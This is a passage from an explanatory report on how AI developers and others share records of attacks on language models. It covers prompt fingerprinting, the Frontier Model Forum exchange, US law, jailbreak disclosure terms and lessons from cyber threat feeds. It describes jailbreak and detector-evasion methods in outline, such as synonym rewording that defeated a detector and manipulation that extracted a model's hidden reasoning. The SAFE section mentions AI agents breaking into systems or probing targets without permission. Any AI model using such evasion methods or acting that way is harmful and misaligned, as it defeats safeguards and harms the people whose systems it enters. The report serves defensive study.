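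BinaryShield distorts embeddings more than Wang and colleagues' noise did. Their noisy embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals. Keeping only the signs and flipping 12% of them would leave a similarity of about 0.6, if the numbers in the embedding follow a bell curve. An attacker would have less information, but could still train a model on fingerprints of known texts.

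The full design also attaches system metadata to each fingerprint, such as the tools the model used and the user's region. Gill and colleagues expect this to reduce false matches, since two attacks that both used an email tool are more likely to be connected. They could not test this because no public dataset includes such metadata. They treat the metadata as harmless to share, although an unusual tool in a small region might narrow the search to a few customers. The content and timing of lookups may also show outsiders that an organisation is dealing with an incident, as Camalan and Celiktas (2026) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Intelligence*.

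All the prompts were in English, and the non-matching pairs in the F1 test were unrelated harmless messages. The test therefore left out the hardest cases, such as a teacher asking how a known jailbreak works. It also left out attackers who reword their prompts to move the fingerprint away from the original.

### Choosing what to share

A fingerprint is most useful to a service that the attacker has already visited. If the service finds a match, it has the text of a similar attack in its own log and can write variants from that. If it finds none, it has only a string of bits to compare with new messages. It cannot write a thousand variants of an attack from those bits, so it cannot use the method that worked best in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

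Other kinds of record suit that purpose better, but each reveals something different:

| What the service shares | Use to the receiver | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Can search logs, write variants and retrain | The user's message and a working attack |
| Fingerprint | Can find similar messages, if both services use the same embedding model | No readable text, but anyone can test guesses against it |
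| Detection rule | Can block known wording immediately | Little about users, but it shows attackers what to avoid |
| Trained classifier | Can block many reworded attacks immediately | Possibly some training texts, and a copy for attackers to practise on |
| Description of the method | Can write variants suited to its own monitor | Little about users, but it explains the attack to anyone who reads it |

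Sharing a detection rule widely is risky because attackers can read it too. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a detector that uses a public list of synonyms to compare messages with known attack phrases. It caught 19 of 20 attacks. After Munirathinam reworded all 20 with synonyms missing from the list, the detector caught none.

A classifier is harder to read than a rule, but an attacker with a copy can probe it privately without limit. It can also contain user data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) describes how malicious training code can hide the first 100 words of a document in the signs of 1,700 of a model's parameters. Ordinary training does not do this deliberately, so the result is mainly a warning about using someone else's training code. *FedMARL-LTI* (2026) warns that when organisations train a model together by exchanging full updates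 to it, the updates can expose how well each organisation defends itself. A classifier may also not work with another developer's model. Anthropic's first-stage check reads signals from inside Anthropic's own model, so another developer could not simply attach it to a different one.

A description of the attack method avoids most of these problems, and in Weng and colleagues' experiments, stored descriptions stopped more attacks than exact texts did. However, descriptions take extra work to write and check. A company could send a fingerprint immediately to find other victims, then send a description when it is ready. The choice of format doesn't settle whether the law protects the company for sharing the record.

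### Signed feeds

A receiver also needs to know that a record comes from a source it trusts. Munirathinam runs a signed feed of attack records. The publisher adds a digital signature to each release, using a private key on a computer that stays offline. The receiving software includes the matching public key and rejects any release whose signature is not valid, so someone who breaks into the distribution servers cannot alter the records unnoticed. The publisher replaces the key by issuing a new version of the software.

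Other parts of computer security have long used signatures this way, for example for software updates. As of July 2026, Munirathinam knew of no other signed feed for attacks on language models. A signature shows who published a record and that nobody has changed it since. If the publisher mistakes a harmless message for an attack, the signature on that record will still be valid.

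## Who shares records of attacks on AI systems today?

Six large AI developers exchange records of jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. They publish no figures on the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exchange helps. Three of the six also share information about attempts to copy their models. Two broader schemes, one from industry and one from the US government, were still plans in the second half of 2026. People outside the companies find jailbreaks too, but confidentiality terms can keep their reports from reaching more than one developer.

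### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 and gave it the task of setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks. It started with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all the members signed a broader agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that it covers:

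- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also explains that the agreement's scope is narrow so that it brings together the teams that build the fixes and spares them reports they cannot act on.

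Companies may use what they receive only for certain safety and security purposes. Without such a rule, a company could use a report about a worrying capability to learn how advanced a rival's next model was. One permitted purpose is generating artificial training data to fix known weaknesses, so a company that receives a jailbreak can write variants of it and retrain its model on them.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum has not said whether the jailbreaks came from users' conversations or from the companies' own testers. Jailbreaks from testers would raise far fewer privacy problems. The Forum has also used the shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for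 biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. Such datasets could help developers reduce false positives, since these prompts are the hardest for a monitor to classify.

There is little evidence that the agreement works. In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and wrote that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. But it has not published how many records the members exchanged, how quickly they acted on them, or whether attacks became less successful. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how much, if at all, the agreement has shortened exposure windows.

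It also leaves out other developers, such as SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A jailbreak that all six members have blocked may still work against a model whose developer hasn't heard of it. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models.

### Sharing information about model copying

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In distillation, someone sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers. It is adversarial when it breaks the terms of service of the company whose model is queried. The three companies were mainly concerned about competitors in China.

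Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter, but *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, says the companies announced it.

OpenAI has since described one case under its own name, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. It describes operators who had been trying since at least early July to extract the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is the internal record a model produces as it works through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the reasoning came out, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. That makes the campaign a form of jailbreak as well as an attempt at copying, so a record of the method could help other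 developers too.

The companies may have a stronger commercial reason to share information about copying than about jailbreaks. If a competitor copies any one of the three companies' models and sells the result cheaply, all three lose business, so each gains when another blocks an attempt. But when a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people outside the industry.

Sharing information about copying is legally riskier. Companies may need to compare user data to recognise one campaign across three services. FDD points out that in 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. According to FDD, this exception has made AI companies cautious.

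### What US law protects

The main US law on such sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It is in force as of early December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

The Act lets companies share two kinds of information with one another and with the government. One is indicators, which are concrete traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file's hash. The other is defensive measures, such as a rule for detecting the attack. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* and the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* set out the protections and their limits:

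| A company's worry | What the Act provides | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues it for sharing or receiving a record | Courts must promptly dismiss the case | The company must have followed the Act's rules |
| Sharing with a rival breaks antitrust law | Exchanging indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity is not a violation | Prices, costs, customer lists and plans for future competition |
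| A regulator uses the record against it | Governments may not use shared records to regulate a company's lawful activities | They may use them when writing rules about cybersecurity threats |
| Sharing breaks a contract | Nothing | Contracts and terms of service remain binding |

One privacy rule requires a company, before sharing an indicator, to remove any information that is not directly related to the threat and that it knows to be personal information about a specific person. The company can review each record or use software to do this automatically, as BinaryShield does in its first step. The rule is part of a US law, which cannot override Europe's GDPR.

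It is less clear whether the Act covers jailbreaks. The antitrust exemption applies only when companies are dealing with a threat to an information system or the information in it. A prompt injection that makes an agent forward a user's emails clearly fits that description. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon fits less well, because it endangers people and may not damage the computer system. A company could argue that anyone who gets round a safeguard has attacked the system. Whether the exemption covers distillation is doubtful for a similar reason, and a list of suspicious accounts might count as a customer list, which the exemption excludes.

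Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he thought the law's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but wanted Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks.

So far Congress has struggled even to keep the Act in force. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with gaps between them. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports that the Act lapsed again on 30 January 2026 and that the president signed a renewal four days later. That renewal ran to 30 September. A law approved on 2 September extended it to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*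 (2026).

A longer extension has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will accept one only if it comes with limits on government pressure over online speech. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill, but not the Senate version, would extend the Act for ten years. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to adopt the House's extension. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, so defenders have to share information faster and need legal certainty to do it.

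The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage to existing sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That could matter more for AI than for the rest of computer security, because most AI companies have only recently begun sharing. The Forum has its own legal arrangements for antitrust compliance, but it has not explained how far they depend on the Act.

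### The government's planned centre

Several US industries, including finance, water and healthcare, each have an information sharing and analysis centre, which collects reports of attacks from its members and passes them on. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed one for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. Such a centre could connect the AI developers in the Forum with the many companies that only use their models.

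Seven months later, in February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency, described the centre as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*). Officials were still deciding how to divide the leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already did.

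There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened. By autumn, a White House task force on AI was working on some of the same problems. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said it had set up three subcommittees, on private operators of infrastructure, on incident reporting and response, and on law enforcement. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the task force met on 12 November and discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The discussions created no new rule or legal protection.

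The cybersecurity agency, which sits in the department that was supposed to lead the centre, has had no visible part in this. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warn that without the agency the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

Reporting rules could also reduce voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell one another less about problems if doing so also obliges them to report those problems to a regulator. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. The Forum is an association of the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow rules, but the incentive it describes is real.

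### A proposed exchange for incidents with AI agents

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports so that the aviation industry can learn from them.

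SAFE would mainly collect reports of damage done by AI agents, rather than attacks on them. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system breaks into someone else's system, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. Members would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts and tool use.

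Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that near misses may be the most valuable records to share. An agent that tests a boundary and fails causes no breach, so its operator has no reason to publish anything. But the same behaviour might succeed at another company running a similar agent. A store of near misses would give defenders something like the notes that attackers already keep on failed attempts.

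SAFE could turn its findings into reusable tests and detection rules that anyone could apply. Krell also observes that misbehaving agents often leave no signature to match or flaw to patch. Simple rules would probably miss many of these cases. A description of what the agent did and why nobody stopped it might be more useful.

Under the draft, a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days where appropriate, and report on its repairs within 90 days.

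SAFE's schedule is too slow to block an attack in progress. In the earlier example of ten services, if the service that notices the attack on Wednesday takes the full four business days to report it, the record arrives the following Tuesday. Even if SAFE passes it on at once and the remaining services update a day later, the exposure window is nine days, compared with four in the original example and eleven without sharing. The schedule is better suited to finding weaknesses that recur across many incidents.

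SAFE would also offer companies no formal legal protection when they admit to something embarrassing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but at that point companies were only commenting on a draft and none had yet had to submit a damaging report. In August the alliance was still asking for comments, and there is no public sign that SAFE has started collecting reports.

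### Reports from outside researchers

Independent researchers find many jailbreaks, and some work on several companies' models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that reports of such jailbreaks often go no further than the developer that first receives them. Both have reported jailbreaks and would benefit from looser rules, but they base their argument largely on the companies' published terms.

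Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes several models explain how to build a chemical weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for such reports, but a researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from revealing jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. Neither clearly allows the researcher to warn another developer, and the 2015 Act does not override these contracts.

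The first developer could still pass the jailbreak on through the Forum, but it doesn't have to, and nobody outside the Forum can check how often this happens. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, offer less and exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

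Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it. Even after a fix, attackers can modify the published jailbreak or use it on other companies' models, where it may still work. The risk to other companies is also a reason to tell them privately, which the current terms do not clearly permit.

Google gives a different reason, which is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is unsuitable. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak and no promise of a response. They also dispute that fixes take so long, arguing that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this for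 attacks close to the original, but a lasting fix for everything an attacker might try next is much harder.

The two authors also suspect less public-spirited motives. A successful jailbreak is bad publicity, and a written report could help someone who later sues the company show that it knew of the danger. Fear of such lawsuits could lead a company to ignore reports altogether. The evidence for this fear is indirect, coming from legal scholars' warnings and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting developers' liability.

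Confidentiality does not have to be this broad. Under the older custom in computer security, a researcher kept a flaw from the public for a few months while the company fixed it, but could privately tell others it affected. Anthropic now has similar rules for one kind of jailbreak. Anyone can report a way of getting Fable 5 to help with hacking, and they do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other developers about it, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

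Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about hacking than about weapons because the US government had put pressure on it over Fable 5. The type of harm may also matter, since software makers can repair the flaws a hacker exploits, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. This justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from another developer whose model has the same weakness.

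As a first step, the two authors propose exceptions in non-disclosure agreements for governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive each report, notify every affected developer at the same time and set a limited period of secrecy for the repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI developers are free to ignore the reports it sends.

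## What has threat sharing in computer security achieved?

AI developers have published almost no results from sharing attack records. Other companies have shared records of ordinary cyberattacks for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of these schemes work. Most shared lists cover only a small part of what attackers do, and many depend on a few contributors. Sharing has worked much better where offenders keep reusing the same material.

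### How much do threat feeds cover?

Security companies and volunteers publish feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. A company can load a feed of internet addresses into its firewall and block every address on it. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) studied 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, collected from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were free, some were commercial, and others came from an exchange that Facebook ran for hundreds of organisations. The paper sorted the address feeds into six categories, such as spam and password guessing, and compared those within each category.

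| Measure | What it means | Main result for address feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many indicators a feed contains | From 1,572 to 425,967 among feeds of scanning addresses |
| Exclusive contribution | The share of a feed's indicators that no other feed in its category lists | A median of 62% for scanning and 97.5% for attacks on software flaws |
| Latency | How long a feed takes to list a new indicator | Typically one to three days for scanning |
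| Coverage | The share of all real indicators of a threat that a feed lists | Under 2% for all the scanning feeds combined |
| Accuracy | The share of a feed's entries that belong there | 33 of 47 feeds had at least one address that nobody could have reached at the time |

Coverage is the hardest of these to measure, because researchers have to know about attacks that the feeds missed. Li and colleagues measured it for scanning, in which a computer contacts many internet addresses in search of weak machines. They used a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses. Few people have a good reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that contacts many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The feeds listed only about 10% of even the busiest scanners, those that had contacted at least 10,000 of the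 telescope's addresses in a day.

The researchers checked accuracy by looking for entries that were obviously wrong. One feed listed an address belonging to GitHub, where programmers store code, and another listed one of Dropbox's. A company that blocked everything on these feeds would have cut its staff off from both services. Larger feeds were not generally more accurate or faster than smaller ones.

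The hash feeds had even less in common. In six of the eight, over 95% of the hashes appeared in no other feed.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about 6 million records that ten public sources had shared between 2014 and 2023. Only about 4% of the data duplicated another source's. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared in the shared data no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a popular service for checking suspicious files and websites. Hashes of malicious files took much longer to appear, which matters because about half of such files are active for only a day, according to earlier research they cite.

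### Do expensive feeds do better?

Some vendors sell much more expensive information, based on their own investigations of particular groups of attackers. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues gained access to the feeds of two leading vendors when one of the researchers interned at a customer. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

Both vendors said they tracked the same 22 groups of attackers, but their lists for these groups had little in common. On average, 2.5% of the file hashes, 2.8% of the internet addresses and 4.0% of the domain names appeared on both lists. The highest figure for any one group was 21%.

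When an indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, the later vendor listed it about a month after the other, on average. This estimate is based on only 44 indicators, of which one vendor listed 16 first and the other listed 28 first. It also excludes indicators that only one vendor listed, which were most of what the vendors found.

This worried the customers less than one might expect. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds, and most cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching every attack. They liked short, carefully checked lists and reports that explained what an alert meant. One said that a paid source had "a negative value for us" because its alarms were mostly false. But few measured the quality of their feeds, and attacks that the feeds missed were hard to notice.

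### What low overlap can mean

Low overlap could mean that there are far more attacks than anyone has recorded, or that different defenders face different attackers. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, helps to explain the difference.

Suppose a biologist catches 200 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 300 fish and finds that 12 of them, or 4%, are marked. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the others, about 4% of all the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake contains about 200 / 0.04 = 5,000 fish.

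The same calculation works for attacks. If one defender has logged 200 attack families, another has logged 300, and 12 families appear in both logs, then

estimated total = 200 × 300 / 12 = 5,000

Together, the two defenders know of 488 different families. Both know of 12 of these, or 2.5%, which is about the same overlap as the two vendors had for file hashes. Pooling more than doubles the number of families the first defender knows of, but the pooled log is still missing nine out of ten families.

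The estimate is only right if a family that one defender has seen is neither more nor less likely than any other to reach the second defender. This often fails, because defenders have different viewpoints. Suppose the first defender protects banks and the second protects hospitals. There are only 950 attack families, and half of them (475) mainly target banks while the other half mainly target hospitals. The defenders' logs contain:

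| | Bank families | Hospital families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank defender | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Hospital defender | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Expected in both logs | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The bank defender has logged 40% of the bank families, so it has probably logged about 6 of the 15 bank families that the hospital defender has logged. By the same reasoning, the two logs probably share about 6 hospital families. The formula again gives an estimate of 5,000 families, although the true total is 950. The pooled log now contains just over half of all families, but nearly everything the bank defender gains from it concerns attacks on hospitals.

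The estimate can also be too low. If both defenders mostly notice famous attacks, or copy records from the same website, their logs will overlap a lot even if both missed thousands of other attacks.

Overlap also depends on what defenders count. If an attacker moves to a new internet address every day, two vendors can both track the attacker and never list the same address. This may explain some of the low overlap for the 22 groups.

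Li and colleagues think both explanations apply to their feeds: there are too many indicators for any one source to capture, and different collection methods pick up different attacks. The telescope provides a separate check on the scanning feeds. It recorded 85% of the addresses on those feeds and about 20 million that they lacked, so the feeds missed most of the scanning.

### A volunteer coalition

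In March 2020 Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the company Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to stop criminals from exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join, and anyone could use its list of malicious domains for free. Within three months it had over 4,000 members. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and studied the list until the beginning of July (*Helping hands*, 2022).

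The coalition accepted 738 people into its main group for submitting indicators, but only 47 submitted any, and ten people made 90% of the contributions. Most of the domains on the final list came from security companies instead.

The coalition also had to keep harmless websites off the list. Volunteers checked submissions by hand at first, but there were too many. The coalition then started using VirusTotal, which checks each domain with dozens of scanners from different companies. If at least ten scanners flagged a domain, it went on the list automatically. The coalition later made exceptions for some trusted companies.

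This rule kept false positives low, but it also kept out most new discoveries, because ten scanners had to recognise a domain before it could be listed. Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted reached the list, which gradually filled with ordinary fraud. Of its 46,832 domains, 2.6% contained a word related to the pandemic, while 2.8% contained the word "whatsapp".

The researchers then checked whether the list gave earlier warning than existing defences, such as browser warnings and the companies that register domains. At least one of these defences had acted against 58.4% of the domains before the coalition listed them, but against only 25.1% of the domains related to the pandemic. The coalition therefore helped most with the new kind of attack it had set out to stop, but domains used in such attacks made up a small part of its list.

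The list also seems to have helped Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious websites. At its lowest point before May 2020, Quad9 blocked only 30% of the domains on the coalition's list. After it began using the list, it blocked almost all of them. It is less clear how many people this protected, because 71% of a sample of 250 newly listed domains were already unavailable when the researchers visited them within four hours of listing.

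Bouwman and colleagues draw three lessons:

- **More members do not automatically produce better information.** A large group of strangers may even discourage people from sharing sensitive discoveries.
- **An open group needs a way of checking contributions that can handle large numbers.** It must do this without rejecting everything that existing tools do not already recognise.
- **Existing defences adapt well to new threats.** When Google's browser warnings covered a domain on the list, they did so before the coalition in 96% of cases.

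### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing under the 2015 Act. It lets companies and government agencies swap indicators by computer almost immediately. The exchange grew until 2020 and then shrank quickly. The figures in the table come from an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (September 2025).

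| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The amount shared did not fall in proportion to the number of participants. In 2021 half the participants left, but sharing fell by only 18%. In 2022 the exchange lost just 15 more participants, but sharing fell by 92%, bringing the total decline over the two years to 93%.

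Most of the drop came from a single federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators. The agency stopped sharing them because of security concerns about moving information from its own system to the exchange, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The auditors did not name the agency or explain the concerns. They also criticised CISA for pausing participant recruitment in May 2022.

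The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private company that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the records in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would have been under 2.3 million.

These figures may overstate the benefits of sharing even in the good years, because they count records without measuring how useful they are. An earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), reported that most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. An analyst cannot tell from an internet address alone whether to block it, search old logs for it or ignore it.

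Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit found the exchange useful, but the auditors had asked 135 organisations for their views and only ten answered, none of them federal agencies. Satisfied users may have been more willing to reply. None of these figures shows how many attacks the exchange stopped, or whether that was worth its running cost of about $1 million a month.

### Free-riding

Free-riders use what others contribute without contributing anything themselves. Suppose that investigating an attack and writing a good record of it costs a company $10,000, and that the record saves each of ten companies, including the one that wrote it, $3,000. The group saves $30,000 in total, but the company that writes the record loses $7,000. Each company would therefore prefer to wait for someone else to do the work, even though each would spend $10,000 and save $30,000 if all ten wrote one record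 each.

Some groups deal with this by making members contribute. One is the Cyber Threat Alliance, which had 33 member companies when Bouwman and colleagues described it. Requiring contributions keeps out small organisations with little to offer, even though they may need the information most.

A contribution rule also has to measure quality, or members can meet it with worthless records. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) scored companies on how correct, relevant and useful their shared information about malicious software was. Several of the companies that had shared the most scored close to zero.

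A group may depend on a few contributors because other members free-ride, or because a few organisations see far more attacks than the rest. The company that revived the US exchange runs a security platform and passes on indicators from its customers, so it has much more to share than an ordinary business. Such a member can benefit a group greatly, but if it leaves, the group loses most of its information, as the US exchange did in 2022.

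### The best case for sharing

Sharing has worked best against images of child sexual abuse. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep lists of hashes of known images. Technology companies check uploaded images against these lists, so they can find copies without storing the known images.

Many companies use PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. Unlike an ordinary hash, a PhotoDNA hash changes little when someone resizes an image or makes other small edits, so it can still match the original.

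The method works because offenders pass the same files around for years. In 2021 Facebook published an analysis of the material it had reported to the National Center over two months in 2020. More than 90% was identical or visually similar to material already reported, and copies of six videos made up more than half of the total. Offenders probably reuse files less than these figures suggest, because companies find known images more easily than new ones. Even so, a single record can block a very large number of copies.

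This case is also unusually favourable for other reasons. The offender wants the image itself, whereas a hacker cares little which internet address or file an attack uses. Once a trained analyst has confirmed that an image is illegal, the record stays correct, while a record of an attacker's internet address may be wrong within weeks because the address has passed to a harmless user. Specialist organisations maintain the lists, so the system does not rely on companies volunteering their own discoveries.

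The lists do not help with new images until somebody finds and records them. This includes new images that people make with AI.

### The pyramid of pain

Computer security has few records as durable as these. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked types of record by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker, and called the ranking the "pyramid of pain". The table lists them from the easiest for an attacker to replace (the bottom of the pyramid) to the hardest (the top), with rough counterparts for attacks on AI systems.

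| What defenders record | Trouble for the attacker | Rough counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Trivial | The exact text of a jailbreak |
| Internet addresses | Easy | A user account |
| Domain names | Simple | A web page containing a prompt injection |
| Traces that an attack leaves on a computer or network | Annoying | Phrases or formatting that recur in many attacks |
| Tools | Challenging | A program that generates jailbreaks |
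| Methods | Tough | A technique, such as disguising a request as role-play |

Suppose criminals steal passwords by sending employees to a fake login page. If a company blocks the page's address, the criminals can move the page within minutes. But if the company introduces security keys that work only on the real website, the criminals have to find a different method, which may take weeks and require skills they lack. A record of the original method therefore stays useful long after a record of the address is out of date.

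The pyramid is a rule of thumb that Bianco did not base on measurements, but it fits Weng and colleagues' finding that AI monitors worked better with descriptions of attacks than with exact texts.

Defenders mostly share records from the bottom of the pyramid. Over 90% of the data that Jin and colleagues collected was malicious web addresses and signatures of malicious files. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that security software could use to detect an attack automatically. Even shared detection rules tend to describe particular files. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) studied public rules in YARA, a language for describing malicious files, and found that the rules mainly covered fixed features of such files and kept up poorly with the changing methods of criminals who break into networks.

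One reason is that a computer can collect and send addresses automatically, while a person has to work out an attacker's method and explain it. The receiver then has to turn the explanation into something its own software can detect. Records of methods last longest, but they also take the most work to write and use.

### Which of these conditions hold for attacks on AI systems?

Novices who attack AI systems reuse popular prompts, much as people who trade abuse images reuse files, so a shared list of those prompts could block many attempts without much effort. It would do little against skilled attackers, who care only about getting the harmful answer and can have a language model reword the prompt as many times as they need.

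AI developers are also more likely than a bank and a hospital to need each other's records, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models and many services use the same few models. If two developers compared their logs and found little in common, that would be a stronger sign that both were missing attacks than the same result would be for a bank and a hospital. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could make this comparison, but they have not published one.

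Jailbreak records are also easier to check. The coronavirus coalition relied on agreement between scanners because its volunteers could not investigate every suspicious website. A developer that receives the text of a jailbreak, rather than just a fingerprint, can test whether it works on its own model, even if no other monitor recognises it.

AI may also make records of attack methods easier to use, because a language model can turn a description of an attack into variants for retraining a monitor. But language models can also help attackers develop new methods. If they make this easy enough, changing methods will cause attackers much less pain than it did when Bianco drew his pyramid.

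AI developers have no obvious advantage in preventing free-riding. A company that shares a jailbreak through the Forum does the work, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. With only six member companies, the others may notice if one contributes nothing. But a group that small could also lose much of its information if one member left.

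## What do immune systems show about remembering attacks, and where do they fail?

Leng, Weng and their colleagues modelled their AI monitors on the immune system, which remembers past infections and uses that memory against later ones. Biologists know a good deal about when this memory fails, and some of those failures could also happen in a monitor. Others depend on how bodies and viruses work.

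### How a body remembers an infection

B cells are white blood cells, and each carries receptors, proteins that bind to some shapes and not others. The body builds these receptors by shuffling and mutating genes, so a few B cells will usually bind to a new virus, though only weakly. Those cells multiply and mutate, and the ones that bind best are most likely to survive and multiply again. *Optimal evolutionary decision-making to store immune memory* (Schnaack and Nourmohammad, 2021) cites research showing that several rounds of this can make binding up to 10,000 times stronger.

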